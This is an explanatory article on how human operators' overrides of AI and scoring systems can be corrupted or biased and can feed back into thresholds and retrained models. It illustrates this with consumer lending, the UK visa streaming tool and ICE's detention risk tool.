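# Insider threats to human oversight of AI: how operators' overrides can be exploited or corrupted, and how organisations guard against it

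## Overrides, thresholds and who controls them

In human oversight of AI, the system usually recommends a decision and a person, the operator, reviews it and may accept or change it. An override is a final decision by the operator that differs from the system's recommendation. Organisations want overrides because AI systems make mistakes, and an operator reviewing the case can catch some of them. The power to override also lets an operator do harm. An insider is a person with authorised access who harms the organisation or those it serves, whether intentionally, through carelessness or because someone else manipulates them. An operator who can change decisions has that kind of access. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and two research institutions, argues that organisations have to secure human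 oversight as well as make it effective.

Consumer lending is a good example because lenders have used statistical scores for decades, and their regulators have named the ways staff depart from those scores and written formulas to measure them. Much of the vocabulary comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the United States.

### One loan application, from score to log

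Suppose an applicant for a car loan scores 188 on the bank's scoring model, a statistical formula that combines her debts, income and payment history into one number. A higher number means a safer borrower. Analysts fit the model to the records of earlier applicants, and each score expresses the odds that an account will be good rather than bad. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin for bank executives, gives an illustration in which a score of 200 corresponds to sixty good accounts for every bad one. If conditions worsen, the same score can come to mean only thirty good accounts for every bad one, while the model still ranks applicants in the right order.

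The bank needs a threshold to decide whether her score of 188 is high enough for a loan. A threshold is the score at which the system's recommendation changes, here from refuse to approve. Lenders call it the cut-off, and this bank has set it at 200. *Cut-Off Score*, an entry in the online Open Risk Manual, describes the choice as a commercial one, in which a lender weighs growth, profit and competitive position against its appetite for risk. Another bank with the same model might choose 185 and lend to her without further review.

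At this bank the recommendation is to refuse the loan. The operator opens the file and finds that the applicant's late payments all fall within a few months two years ago, when she was ill. Hospital records document her illness and recovery, so the operator approves the loan. The bank logs this as an override, recording the score, the cut-off, the recommendation, the final decision, the operator's name, the date and a reason. Under the OCC's categories, this is an informational override, because it rests on facts that the model lacks. The other categories are policy overrides, where management has special rules for certain kinds of application, and intuitive overrides, which rest on "gut feeling".

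Managers receive reports from the log that group the overrides by reason. Once the loans have aged, analysts compare how the overridden and ordinary cases performed. The bank also uses the log as part of the evidence when it reconsiders its cut-off or builds a new model.

### Why lenders allow overrides at all

Some circumstances that bear directly on whether someone will repay, such as a documented medical problem, are too rare for a lending model's historical data to cover, or need interpretation. Stanley Longhofer, a real-estate economist, makes this point in Community Investments' *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of views that a Federal Reserve committee gathered. He adds that research has found such irregularities to be more common among lower-income and minority households, so a lender that forbade overrides would probably turn away creditworthy people from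 those groups more often than others.

Some laws also require that a person can step in. Under Article 18 of the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, in the final text from the Council of the EU (2023), a consumer can demand human intervention where a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer is entitled to an explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The review does not guarantee a different outcome. The same article allows a lender to grant credit only where the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet the obligations, so an operator who wants to approve credit despite a negative assessment presumably has to correct the assessment rather than ignore it. The rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive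 II (CCD2)* (2026). The EU AI Act contains separate oversight duties for high-risk systems.

Longhofer dislikes the word "override" for mortgages. He argues that a scoring model sorts applications into yes, no and maybe, and that the maybes need human judgment anyway, so a person who approves one doesn't overrule the model. His argument has some merit. Some lenders formalise the idea with a cut-off band, sending applications that score between, for example, 190 and 210 to an analyst and leaving the analyst's decisions out of their override figures. The OCC calls that exclusion inappropriate and recommends measuring from the top of the band, so that an approval at 195 would count as an override. The OCC's position is the safer one against misuse, because analysts have the most discretion within the band, and a lender that doesn't count overrides there knows least about how its staff use that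 discretion.

### Low-side and high-side overrides

Overrides run in two directions. A low-side override approves a case below the cut-off, as with the applicant at 188. A high-side override refuses a case at or above it. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of cases reviewed, counted separately for each direction, and the OCC's *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook for bank examiners, contains the formulas for a lender that counts every applicant:

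- low-side override rate = approvals below the cut-off ÷ all applicants below the cut-off
- high-side override rate = refusals at or above the cut-off ÷ all applicants at or above the cut-off

The choice of denominator matters, because a pooled override rate can hide how often operators approve applicants whom the model rated too risky. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, 200 below the cut-off and 800 at or above it, and that operators approve 30 of the 200 and refuse 16 of the 800. The low-side override rate is 15% and the high-side rate is 2%. A manager who saw only the pooled rate of 4.6% (46 overrides in 1,000 applications) would not know that the low-side rate was so high.

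An override in either direction can be corrective, meaning that it repairs an error of the system, or corrupt, meaning that the operator made it for a reason the organisation would reject, whether through bribery, coercion, deception or private preference. Who gains from a corrupt override depends on its direction. A corrupt low-side override benefits the applicant, who receives money that the bank's rules would have withheld, and perhaps a broker who earns a fee when the loan goes through. The bank bears the loss if the borrower defaults. People tend to think of these cases when they think of bribery, because someone outside the bank wants the loan approved and may pay for it.

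A corrupt high-side override denies a loan to someone who qualified. The bank forgoes the interest, and it is harder to see who gains. The operator may only be satisfying a prejudice. A competitor may also profit. Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee, a coalition of community groups, warns in Community Investments that a refusal can push a creditworthy borrower into the higher-cost subprime market, and some lender there collects the difference. The rejected applicant has a reason to complain, unlike the beneficiary of a corrupt approval, but may never learn that the score was high enough.

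### Power over one case and power over all later cases

The operator who approved the loan at 188 used override authority, the power to change the outcome of a single case. Whoever set the cut-off at 200 used threshold authority, the power to change the rule, score weights or cut-off for all later cases. Lenders often treat override authority as a staffing question. Stein, for instance, wants only a few senior people to hold it, arguing that there is more room for unequal treatment when more people can override decisions. This reduces the number of people whose honesty the bank depends on, but each of them then handles more of the cases.

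The power to change a threshold affects far more people than the power to override a single recommendation. If the bank moves its cut-off from 200 to 185, every future applicant who scores between 185 and 199 gets a recommendation to approve. The choice of threshold also determines who bears the resulting harms and losses. Dan Immergluck, a researcher on fair lending, asks in Community Investments what standard should apply when a lower threshold would reduce the harm to minority applicants but raise loan losses, and whether the lender or the regulator should set that standard. Such questions belong to senior management or public authorities, not to staff who review individual files.

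In practice the two powers overlap, because organisations use overrides as evidence about the rule. This is reasonable, since if experienced staff keep approving people whom the model rates as bad risks, and those people keep repaying, the model is probably missing something. In its guidance on model risk, the OCC (2011) told banks to analyse overrides as part of routine monitoring. It said that a high rate of overrides, or an override process that consistently improves the model's performance, is often a sign that the model needs revision or redevelopment. Eight years earlier, Michael LaCour-Little of Wells Fargo Home Mortgage had suggested in Community Investments that a high override rate may mean it is time to redevelop the score.

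Evidence that overrides improve performance is a better reason to lower a cut-off than a high override rate. To show that performance has improved, a bank needs outcomes, and corrupt approvals that end in default will count against the change. The override rate doesn't distinguish between motives. An operator who approves thirty people below the cut-off adds thirty overrides to the count, whether the motive was sound judgment or money. If management responds by lowering the cut-off, that operator has helped to change a rule they had no permission to change. Later corrupt approvals are also harder to trace. If the new cut-off is 185, an approval at 188 agrees with the recommendation, so it no longer appears in the log as an override, and the low-side rate may well fall.

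In the same passage, the OCC asked banks to look beyond the number of overrides by evaluating the reasons for them and tracking how the overridden cases turned out. In 1997 it had already called for banks to phase out overrides they could not show to be effective. It also recognised innocent explanations for a high override rate, such as a changeover from human judgment to automated scoring that staff do not yet trust. The danger is that a bank will act on the count alone, which is tempting because the count is available at once and the other checks take time.

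The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued jointly in April 2026, replaced the 2011 guidance. It is non-binding, excludes generative and agentic AI, and has no passage on overrides. People who override a model can still influence how it is later changed, though, because the agencies say that user feedback improves later development and treat adjustment or redevelopment as a normal response when a model stops performing as expected.

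### Four operators, one log entry

Suppose four operators each approve an applicant who scored 188, and each gives the same reason: late payments during an illness, since resolved.

One of them has read genuine hospital records and drawn the right conclusion. Hers is a corrective override, and the reason overrides exist.

Another operator is biased. He asks for hospital records when he feels at ease with an applicant, and lets the recommendation stand for everyone else. Each of his approvals may be sound, but he is wrong not to give other applicants the same help. This kind of bias has been documented in lending. Immergluck cites the Deposit Guaranty case, in which a lender favoured non-minority applicants in its override process. Stein reports tests by fair housing councils in California in which bank staff less often gave customers of colour key information that could have strengthened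 their applications.

An operator may override the system and approve a loan because she relied on forged records or because somebody threatened her. The operator who relied on forged records is honest and would defend her decision if asked. Her override is still corrupt, because the word describes the reason for the decision, not the operator's character. Another operator may take money for the approval and enter an acceptable reason.

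Overrides by a bribed operator and a deceived one produce matching log entries. Even the reason field may not distinguish them, because the operator fills it in. The bribed operator has a strong incentive to enter something plausible, and the deceived one enters what she believes.

Loan outcomes are a better check, but a slow one. The OCC notes that the creditworthiness of accepted applicants normally does not become apparent for up to 18 to 24 months after the loan begins. Even then, a single outcome proves little. If twenty borrowers with a score of 188 repay for every one who defaults, a bribed approval at that score will most likely end in repayment, unless people who pay bribes are much worse risks than their scores suggest. Occasionally, a loan approved carefully and honestly will default. A difference might emerge over hundreds of loans, but a smaller bank can need six to twelve months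 or longer to make enough loans for valid statistics. A cluster of bad loans also would not show whether the operator was corrupt or had been deceived by a good forger.

To check overrides for bias, OCC examiners compare applicants approved by override with applicants from legally protected groups who scored about as well but were refused, and ask whether those refused were equally qualified. They need information about applicants who got no override, and about qualifications that an override log does not contain. The comparison can reveal a difference in treatment, but it does not establish the motive.

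High-side overrides are worse in this respect, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, where outcomes are seen only for cases decided one way, such as loans that a bank granted. However long it waits, the bank cannot tell from its records whether an operator wrongly refused a reliable borrower or rightly refused someone who would have defaulted.

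## How repeated overrides change an AI system

A bank that cannot tell good overrides from bad ones may still use its override log to adjust the scoring model. The overrides then change what the system recommends to every operator, and the operators' responses go into the next adjustment, creating a feedback loop. Overrides can enter this loop when analysts move the threshold, retrain the model on operators' decisions, or retrain it on outcome data that the overrides have left incomplete. Colleagues who copy an operator's overrides add to all of these effects.

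### Moving the threshold to match the operators

An organisation whose operators often override its system may conclude that the system's threshold is wrong, as happened with the tool that US immigration authorities use in detention decisions. Analysts take the operators' final decisions from some period, work out which threshold would have flagged the same share of cases, and install it. The system then gives a different recommendation for every case between the old threshold and the new one, and overrides become rarer, as they do for the lender that lowers its threshold to 185.

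In an invented example, a system scores cases from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning greater risk, and flags every case that scores 60 or more. The cases are spread evenly across the scale. Operators who handle 10% of the cases flag from 50 instead, either because they think the threshold should be lower or because someone pays them to. All other operators accept the system's recommendations.

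The system alone would flag 40% of cases. In the first quarter the overriding operators flag 50% of theirs and the others flag 40%, which makes 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 40% = 41% overall. To reproduce that share, the analysts must flag the top 41% of scores, so they move the threshold to 59. In general:

new threshold = old threshold + q(c − old threshold)

Here q is the share of cases that the overriding operators handle (0.1), and c is the lowest score they flag (50). The gap between the threshold and c shrinks by a tenth each quarter, so after n quarters the threshold is 50 + 10 × 0.9ⁿ.

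| Quarters elapsed | Threshold | Share the system flags | Share of all cases overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 59 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 58.1 | 41.9% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 54.8 | 45.2% | 0.5% |
| In the limit | 50 | 50% | 0% |

Operators who handle only a tenth of the caseload can move the threshold all the way from 60 to 50, because the operators who handle the rest accept the system's recommendations. When the system starts flagging from 59 instead of 60, so do they, and their decisions never move the threshold back towards 60. The only operators who move it are those who depart from the recommendation, and they all move it towards 50. The size of q therefore affects how fast the threshold drifts, but not where it ends up. If the overriding operators handled only 1% of cases, the threshold would still be at 59.3 after seven quarters and would need about seventeen years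 to cover half the distance, but it would also end up at 50.

Operators who exercise independent judgment do affect where the threshold settles. Suppose a further 30% of cases go to people who ignore the recommendation and flag from 60 because they think 60 is right. The threshold then settles at 57.5, the average of 50 and 60 weighted by the caseloads of the two groups that decide for themselves. The 60% of cases where operators accept the recommendation have no effect on this result.

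Overrides fall by half within seven quarters, which would reassure a manager who watched only them, while the system flags about an eighth more people than it did at the start. The example depends on analysts who reset the threshold mechanically and never compare it with outcomes. An organisation that followed the OCC's old advice to look beyond the number of overrides might notice the problem.

### Following the majority instead

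Analysts could instead look at each score separately and adopt the decision made in most cases. At a score of 55, the overriding operators flag their 10% of the cases and the others pass the remaining 90%, so the system keeps passing such cases and the threshold stays at 60. Under this method, operators who accept recommendations help protect the current threshold, because each acceptance counts as a vote for it. Once the overriding operators handle more than half the cases, the threshold drops to 50 in a single update.

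If the operators who flag from 50 are right and the system is wrong, a majority rule blocks their overrides too, and the organisation loses the corrections it wanted people to make. The rule also works only if enough operators share each kind of case to outvote one another. Organisations often divide work by language, region or product, so one operator may handle all the cases in a category. If the analysts set a threshold for each category, or retrain a model that takes the category as an input, that operator alone determines the result for that category. Within the category q equals 1, and under either update rule the threshold moves from 60 to 50 at once. A check on total caseloads would not reveal the problem, because the operator may handle only one case in a hundred across the whole organisation.

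### Retraining on the final decisions

Retraining can change a system more than moving a threshold does. Analysts collect past cases, treat the final human decision in each as the correct answer, and fit the model again. The new weights can raise or lower the scores of particular kinds of applicant without changing everyone else's. If a corrupt operator keeps approving weak applications from one broker's clients, the model may learn to treat whatever those clients have in common as a sign of a good application. Training on human decisions is understandable, because organisations don't have to wait for the outcome of each case.

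Most of those "correct answers" will be the model's own recommendations, which operators have accepted and the organisation has recorded as human decisions. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied models retrained on a mixture of their own labels and fresh human ones. Their introductory example is a data set of photographs of women in healthcare, two thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, with nothing in the pictures to distinguish the two. A model that always gives the most likely answer labels every new photograph "nurse", and retraining on those labels makes the imbalance worse. The ratio stays the same if the model instead labels a random two thirds as nurses.

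They also proved a limit on how far such a process can go. Let δ be the most by which the bias of a model's labels can differ from the bias of the data that trained it. If each round adds m cases with human labels and k cases with model labels, then the total amplification of bias never exceeds

(m + k)/m × δ

however many rounds follow. When people label half the new cases, the limit is 2δ. When they label a tenth, it is 10δ, and as their share approaches zero the limit grows without bound.

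Taori and Hashimoto's experiments broadly matched the theory. Image classifiers retrained in a loop remained stable on data with skewed labels. Gender bias grew significantly in a task where models identified who was doing what in photographs. Models that generated text became more toxic and repetitive with each round, though much less so when they chose words randomly according to their probabilities than when they searched for the most probable text. Retraining made the image classifiers more accurate but also more biased, so an organisation that tracked only accuracy would have counted the update as a success.

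The theorem assumes that the fresh human labels are sound, which is in doubt when overrides may be corrupt. In the threshold example, the only people who label cases afresh are the operators who flag from 50. If the reasoning carries over, the theorem guarantees that the model will stay close to those operators. Bias amplification and corrupt overrides also call for opposite update rules. A model that reproduces the shares in its data avoids exaggerating a bias, but it passes on a corrupt minority's decisions in proportion to their number. Following the majority excludes that minority but amplifies whatever the majority already does. It seems unlikely that any update rule can solve both problems without some labels from outside the loop, such as those in an anchor sample, a set of cases whose correct answers someone has established independently of the operators and the system.

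### Outcomes that an override prevents

A lender can train its model on repayments instead of on its operators' decisions. But the problem of selective labels remains, because refused applicants have no repayments to record.

Suppose 100 loan applicants from one district all score above a bank's cut-off, and 95 of them would repay. An operator with a private grudge against the district refuses 80 of them more or less at random. The bank makes 20 loans and sees perhaps one default. A model trained on these outcomes still estimates a default rate of about 5%, but from 20 loans instead of 100, and the data don't show that the bank turned away about 76 good borrowers. If the bank trains the model on final decisions instead, the model learns an 80% refusal rate for the district. If analysts fill in the missing outcomes by counting every refused applicant as a bad risk, they record 81 bad cases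 out of 100, 80 of them because of the operator's grudge.

Nasraoui and Shafto (2016), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, describe the same one-sidedness in systems that recommend films or filter search results. If a system shows people only what it predicts they will find relevant, their responses can reveal that a recommended item was irrelevant, but never that a rejected one was relevant. Nasraoui and Shafto call the region where the system gets no responses a blind spot. Their purely theoretical model can include some cases that arrive independently of the system's predictions, and these can correct the system. A lender could do the equivalent by approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse, and accepting the losses.

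How long the error lasts depends on how often such cases get through. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, simulated a video platform with two groups of users, one more interested in a certain video than the other. The platform retrained its model only on users to whom it had recommended the video. The model's errors soon disappeared for the more interested group but persisted for the other, because the platform rarely recommended the video to them. Noise in the data led to occasional recommendations, which were enough to correct the model in the long run. If an operator refuses everyone in a category, the model has no such exceptions to learn from.

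Sometimes the outcome is recorded, but the decision has changed it. Actuaries Digital's *Beware the algorithmic feedback loop* describes insurers that use a model to decide which injured workers need a different course of treatment. If the treatment works, people whom the model rated as likely to be off work for a long time recover sooner, and in the new data they no longer look like high-risk cases. Similarly, when a doctor acts on a clinical model's warning and the patient stays well, the record can look like a false alarm, and a model retrained on it may give fewer warnings about similar patients.

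### Colleagues who copy the new pattern

An operator's overrides can also influence other operators. A new member of staff looks through old files to see how the office handles a borderline case, finds that an experienced colleague flags from 50, and does the same. The system hasn't been changed yet, but more cases now carry the same override, which raises q in the drift formula. If copying doubles q from 0.1 to 0.2, the threshold reaches 52.1 after seven quarters instead of 54.8. Copying matters more under a majority rule, because it can turn a minority that has no effect into a majority that moves the threshold all the way. How readily operators copy one another in a real office can't be calculated from the formula and would have to be measured.

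Colleagues can also pick up the pattern from the system itself. Once the threshold has fallen to 58.1, an operator who accepts every recommendation flags cases scoring 59 that she would have passed six months earlier, even if she has never met the people whose overrides moved the threshold. This makes the change harder to trace, because an auditor who compares operators with their peers will see smaller differences each quarter.

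### Where these routes fit among known feedback loops

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback loops in automated decisions and sorted the loops into five types by what the decision alters. An override can start any of these types.

| Type of loop | What the decision alters | How an override could start it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies in future | People who hear of unfair refusals stop applying |
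| Individual | The person's real circumstances | A refused loan leaves a sound business short of cash |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | A borrower approved by override repays, and her credit score rises |
| ML model | The data that train the model | A refusal leaves no repayment record |
| Outcome | The result that the model tries to predict | An operator approves a loan at a higher interest rate, which makes default likelier |

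Selective labels are the standard example of the ML model loop. Retraining on final decisions also fits this loop because the decisions become training data, although Pagan and colleagues mostly discuss missing data. Resetting a threshold does not clearly fit any of their five loops. Their diagram of a decision system includes a rule, usually a simple threshold, that turns predictions into decisions, but none of the loops feeds back into that rule. They consider the classification open to extension, and a threshold loop would be a natural addition.

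The classification also has no clear place for a corrupt operator. Pagan and colleagues treat feedback loops as a consequence of making decisions in sequence, and distinguish them from data poisoning, in which an attacker deliberately corrupts the training data. Their category of adversarial loops covers people who are subject to decisions, such as a borrower who opens extra credit lines to look more creditworthy. An operator who sells approvals acts deliberately, like an attacker, but he may not intend to change the model, and he changes it through ordinary decisions that the organisation chose to use as training data.

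Some loops correct a system's errors. In another simulation by the same researchers, the system began by underestimating one group's interest, and a feature loop gradually removed the error by supplying accurate new information. Corrective overrides improve a system in much the same way, so removing operators altogether would preserve the system's mistakes.

### The UK visa-streaming tool

Between 2015 and 2020 the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications Green, Amber or Red, for low, medium or high risk. The tool rated each application using a series of yes/no questions, and according to its critics, the ratings incorporated earlier refusals. An officer then decided the application. Officially, the rating governed only how closely the officer examined it. The best evidence on how the tool worked in practice comes from *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations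 in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017), by David Bolt, the official inspector of borders and immigration. Bolt counted refusals of Green applications and approvals of Red ones as departures from the rating, so they are the nearest equivalent to overrides.

Officers often departed from the tool's rating. In January and February 2017 the Croydon office refused 3.64% of 13,560 Green applications for visit visas and approved 48.59% of 6,421 Red ones, over 3,600 departures in two months. The tool did not dictate decisions, but working conditions favoured agreement with it. Croydon expected an officer to decide 75 Green applications a day but only 25 Red ones, and it concentrated its routine checks on decisions that departed from the rating. When inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them. Bolt warned of confirmation bias, in which officers look for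 evidence that supports the rating and neglect evidence against it, and of a risk that the tool would become "a de facto decision-making tool". UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that the claimants in the later court case cited him as having found that it had already become one, a stronger claim than he made.

Human decisions fed back into the ratings in at least one way. Bolt found that staff regularly updated the tool with feedback from decision makers, along with intelligence and data on known immigration abuses. Decisions may also have affected the ratings through nationality. The law allowed officials to examine applications from some nationalities more rigorously if a minister had approved a list of them. Under the UK Government's *Equality (Transit Visa, Entry Clearance ...) Authorisation* (2011), a nationality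 qualified for the list if, in any one of the previous three months, its visa refusals, adverse decisions and breaches of immigration law together exceeded both 150 and 50 for every 1,000 people admitted.

Refusals alone could meet that test. Imagine that 4,000 people of one nationality apply in a month, officers refuse 200, and the other 3,800 all travel. That makes about 53 refusals for every 1,000 admissions, so the nationality qualifies even though nobody has broken a rule. Each refusal raises the rate in two ways, by adding an adverse event and by reducing the number of people admitted. The formula also handles the problem of selective labels badly. Someone refused a visa has no opportunity to overstay or to go home on time, and the formula counts the refusal in place of that missing outcome.

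The 2011 authorisation was no longer in force when the tool came into general use. A new one replaced it on 26 February 2015. The ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2015) mentions "statistical and intelligence-based evidence" and a quarterly review of the list, but gives no formula. The claim that refusals counted after that date rests on later accounts. UK Human Rights Blog lists refusals among the "adverse events" that could put a nationality on the list, and reports that applicants of a listed nationality were automatically rated Red. Actuaries Digital, drawing on a book by Jack Maxwell and Joe Tomlinson, reports that updates to the model counted negative decisions as breaches.

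The charity Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI) challenged the tool in court with help from Foxglove, a legal non-profit. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an account from the claimants' own barristers, reports JCWI's argument that applicants of "suspect" nationalities were more likely to be refused, and that the Home Office then used the high refusal rate to justify keeping those nationalities on the list. JCWI argued that this made the tool irrational, and that using nationality was unlawful race discrimination. Foxglove also claimed that some universities and charities had given up trying to bring colleagues from certain countries to Britain, as EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications* reports. If so, there was also a sampling loop, because refusals affected who applied.

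The Home Office confirmed in correspondence that nationality was one of the factors the tool used. In August 2020 it agreed to stop using the tool and to disregard nationality while it redesigned the process. It denied that the tool was discriminatory and did not accept JCWI's allegations. JCWI called this a successful court challenge and said the decision "effectively concedes the claim", but the case ended before any court ruled on it.

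The documents show that nationality affected the ratings, that refusals counted towards the nationality list under the 2011 rules, and that officers refused Red applications far more often than Green ones, but not that refusals raised a particular nationality's rating and so caused further refusals. The gap in refusal rates would also appear if the tool had identified risky applications correctly. To separate the two explanations, the Home Office would have needed to compare outcomes for applicants with the same circumstances but different ratings, or to have processed some applications without a rating. For risk models in general, Actuaries Digital similarly recommends a control group, ideally chosen at random.

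## The US immigration detention tool: overrides that led to new thresholds

The British documents do not show whether visa officers' decisions changed the ratings. In the United States, officials at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wrote that they were changing a risk tool to match its operators' decisions. ICE arrests, detains and deports people for breaches of immigration law. Its tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, recommends whether to detain someone while their case continues.

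The idea for the tool came from a 2009 ICE study known as the Schriro Report. According to *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* (Koulish, 2018), the report presented risk assessment as a remedy for excessive detention. ICE would identify dangerous people and use alternatives to detention more often for the rest. ICE adapted the tool from the criminal courts, where similar tools had reduced pretrial detention, and had introduced it nationwide by January 2013.

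Most of the evidence on how the tool worked comes from *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020). Evans and Koulish obtained the government's records through freedom-of-information requests and a lawsuit. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, at first said it had no records relevant to two of the requests. Under a settlement signed in January 2017, it released rules, training materials, internal memos, summary data on 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, and detailed data on 2,500 of those assessments. Evans and Koulish found 19 versions of the algorithm in the records. They also asked for the data that justified the choice of risk factors and their weights, but received none.

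### From arrest to recommendation

Suppose ICE takes custody of a man whom police have charged with driving without a licence. He was convicted of the same offence three years ago. He lives with his wife, a US citizen, has been at the same address for two years and carries valid identification. An ICE officer interviews him, completes the assessment and finds no "special vulnerabilities" such as serious illness or pregnancy. The software checks whether the law requires his detention and determines that it does not.

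The software then calculates two scores. The public-safety score adds points for charges and convictions, depending on how serious and how old they are, and for factors such as open warrants for violent crimes and gang membership. Under the original rules, each of the man's driving offences is worth 2 points, so he scores 4. The flight-risk score adds points for signs that someone may abscond and subtracts points for ties to the community. He gets −1 for living with family, −1 for his settled address, −2 for his wife's citizenship and −1 for his identification, for a total of −5.

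Two thresholds divide each score into low, medium and high risk. Originally, a public-safety score of 0 to 4 was low, 5 to 11 medium, and 12 or more high. A flight-risk score of −5 or lower was low, −4 to 1 medium, and 2 or more high. For most people whom the law did not require ICE to detain, the tool combined the two risk levels as follows.

| Flight risk | Low public-safety risk | Medium public-safety risk | High public-safety risk |
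|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Release | No recommendation | Detain, bond possible |
| Medium | No recommendation | No recommendation | Detain, bond possible |
| High | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible |

The man is low on both scores, so the tool recommends release. The officer records whether they agree and can add comments. A supervisor then makes the final decision, and must give a written reason for departing from the recommendation. The supervisor sees the risk levels on screen and can look up the factors behind them, but doesn't have to. The officer and the supervisor are both operators, but only the supervisor's final decision can be an override.

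When the table gives no recommendation, ICE labels the result "supervisor to determine". The supervisor can then detain or release the person without an override or special justification. HSToday, a trade publication on homeland security, reports that the tool gave no recommendation in 41,971 of 228,095 assessments (18.4%) between July 2012 and December 2013.

### Why supervisors overrode the tool

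By February 2013 supervisors were overriding 25% of recommendations. ICE's own analysis, which Evans and Koulish obtained, identified the most common causes.

The biggest was expedited removal, a fast procedure in which immigration officers can order someone's removal without a hearing. The tool recommended detention with the possibility of bond, money a detainee can pay to be released while the case continues. Supervisors changed this to detention without bond. Since the law requires detention in these cases, the overrides appear to have been corrections. By August 2013 ICE had changed the tool to recommend detention without bond automatically.

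Drink-driving and drug-driving came next. In roughly 30% of cases that involved such a charge or conviction, supervisors refused bond although the tool had recommended it. The law left detention in these cases to ICE's discretion, and its field offices had different policies. Some automatically detained people arrested for drink-driving, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. Headquarters had told staff that the tool did not replace local guidance on bond. It planned to check that the scores for these cases reflected current ICE policy, and to change them if necessary, rather than tell the stricter offices to follow the tool.

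Supervisors were stricter than the tool overall, but they also released more people than it recommended. Around the time of the national launch, the tool recommended detention without bond for 47% of people, and supervisors imposed it on 76%. The tool recommended release for 0.8%, and supervisors released about 10%. Many of those releases probably came from the one in five cases that had no recommendation.

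### The January 2014 change

In January 2014 ICE headquarters told its field offices that it was changing the scores to bring the tool closer to ICE's priorities and to its staff's "actual Detain/Release decisions". It moved the thresholds on both scores and expected supervisors to override the tool less often as a result.

| Risk level | Public-safety score, before | Public-safety score, after | Flight-risk score, before | Flight-risk score, after |
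|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 | −5 or lower | −2 or lower |
| Medium | 5 to 11 | 4 to 8 | −4 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| High | 12 or more | 9 or more | 2 or more | 3 or more |

The man with two driving offences still scored 4 for public safety, but 4 was now a medium risk, and the tool no longer recommended his release. Some offences also gained points. Possession of drugs other than marijuana went from 2 points to 4, so a single recent charge was enough to rule out a release recommendation. Scores from 9 to 11 moved from medium to high risk, and the tool now recommended detention without bond for people in that range whose flight risk was medium or high. The original rules had reserved that recommendation for people who had removal orders or whose charges made detention mandatory.

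Other parts of the change favoured release. Living with immediate family and having a settled address now took 3 points each off the flight-risk score, instead of 1. ICE also changed the table so that people with a low public-safety risk and a medium flight risk got a recommendation to release. Those with a low public-safety risk and a high flight risk got no recommendation, instead of a recommendation to detain. Petty theft and illegal re-entry fell from 4 points to 2. A woman with no criminal record who lives with her family at a settled address would have scored −2 for flight risk under the old rules and received no recommendation. Under the new rules she scores −6, and the tool recommends release.

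Headquarters expected changes in both directions to reduce overrides, which suggests that supervisors had been overriding the tool both to detain people and to release them.

The change also affected what counted as an override. A supervisor who detained the man with two driving offences in 2013 was overriding the tool and had to explain why. By February 2014 the tool made no recommendation in such a case, so the same decision was not recorded as an override. The supervisor would also see "medium risk" on the screen, without being told that the same facts had been low risk a month earlier. Similarly, the bank that lowers its cut-off to 185 no longer records approvals at 188 as overrides.

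Evans and Koulish found no evidence in the records that people whom the tool rated low-risk had gone on to commit crimes after release. As far as the records show, ICE made the scores stricter because supervisors were detaining people with criminal histories, and it did not check whether those people were dangerous. Selective labels would have limited any such check, but ICE was releasing about a tenth of the people it processed and could at least have looked at what they did next. Unlike the analysts in the drift formula, ICE's officials rewrote the scores, thresholds and table together and chose which decisions to accommodate.

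### Dissent under an unchanged tool

When an agency keeps changing its tool, overrides could fall because staff are deciding differently or because the tool's recommendations have moved closer to their decisions. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, tried to separate these explanations by studying periods when ICE used a single version of its tool. While the rules stay fixed, the same facts produce the same recommendation, so a change in the override rate must come from the staff, their cases or the information they enter.

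They measure "dissent", which they define chiefly as supervisors' overrides but often describe as officers' objections, so it only approximates the override rate. In the year after the November 2012 election, dissent under Version 2.3 fell from 30% to a little over 15%. Under Version 6.3, which ICE used from May 2015, it rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached.

Koulish and Calvo suggest that the earlier fall may reflect staff getting used to the tool. Some of it may instead have come from a rule change. Evans and Koulish date the correction for expedited removal, which dealt with the largest single cause of overrides, to between February and August 2013, within the same year. ICE was also still introducing the tool to new offices during the first months.

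The rise before the 2016 election is harder to explain, because staff had already had years to adapt. Koulish and Calvo think it was political. ICE agents had sued the Obama administration in 2012 over its enforcement policies, and their union endorsed Donald Trump in September 2016. To test for bias, Koulish and Calvo compared dissent in cases with low and high public-safety risk. Under Version 6.3, staff dissented in 20.3% of low-risk cases and 1.7% of high-risk ones, a gap of 18.6 percentage points. In a statistical model, measured differences between the cases, including workload, accounted for 8.7 points of the gap. Koulish and Calvo call the remaining 9.9 points "punitive bias", which they found grew as the election approached.

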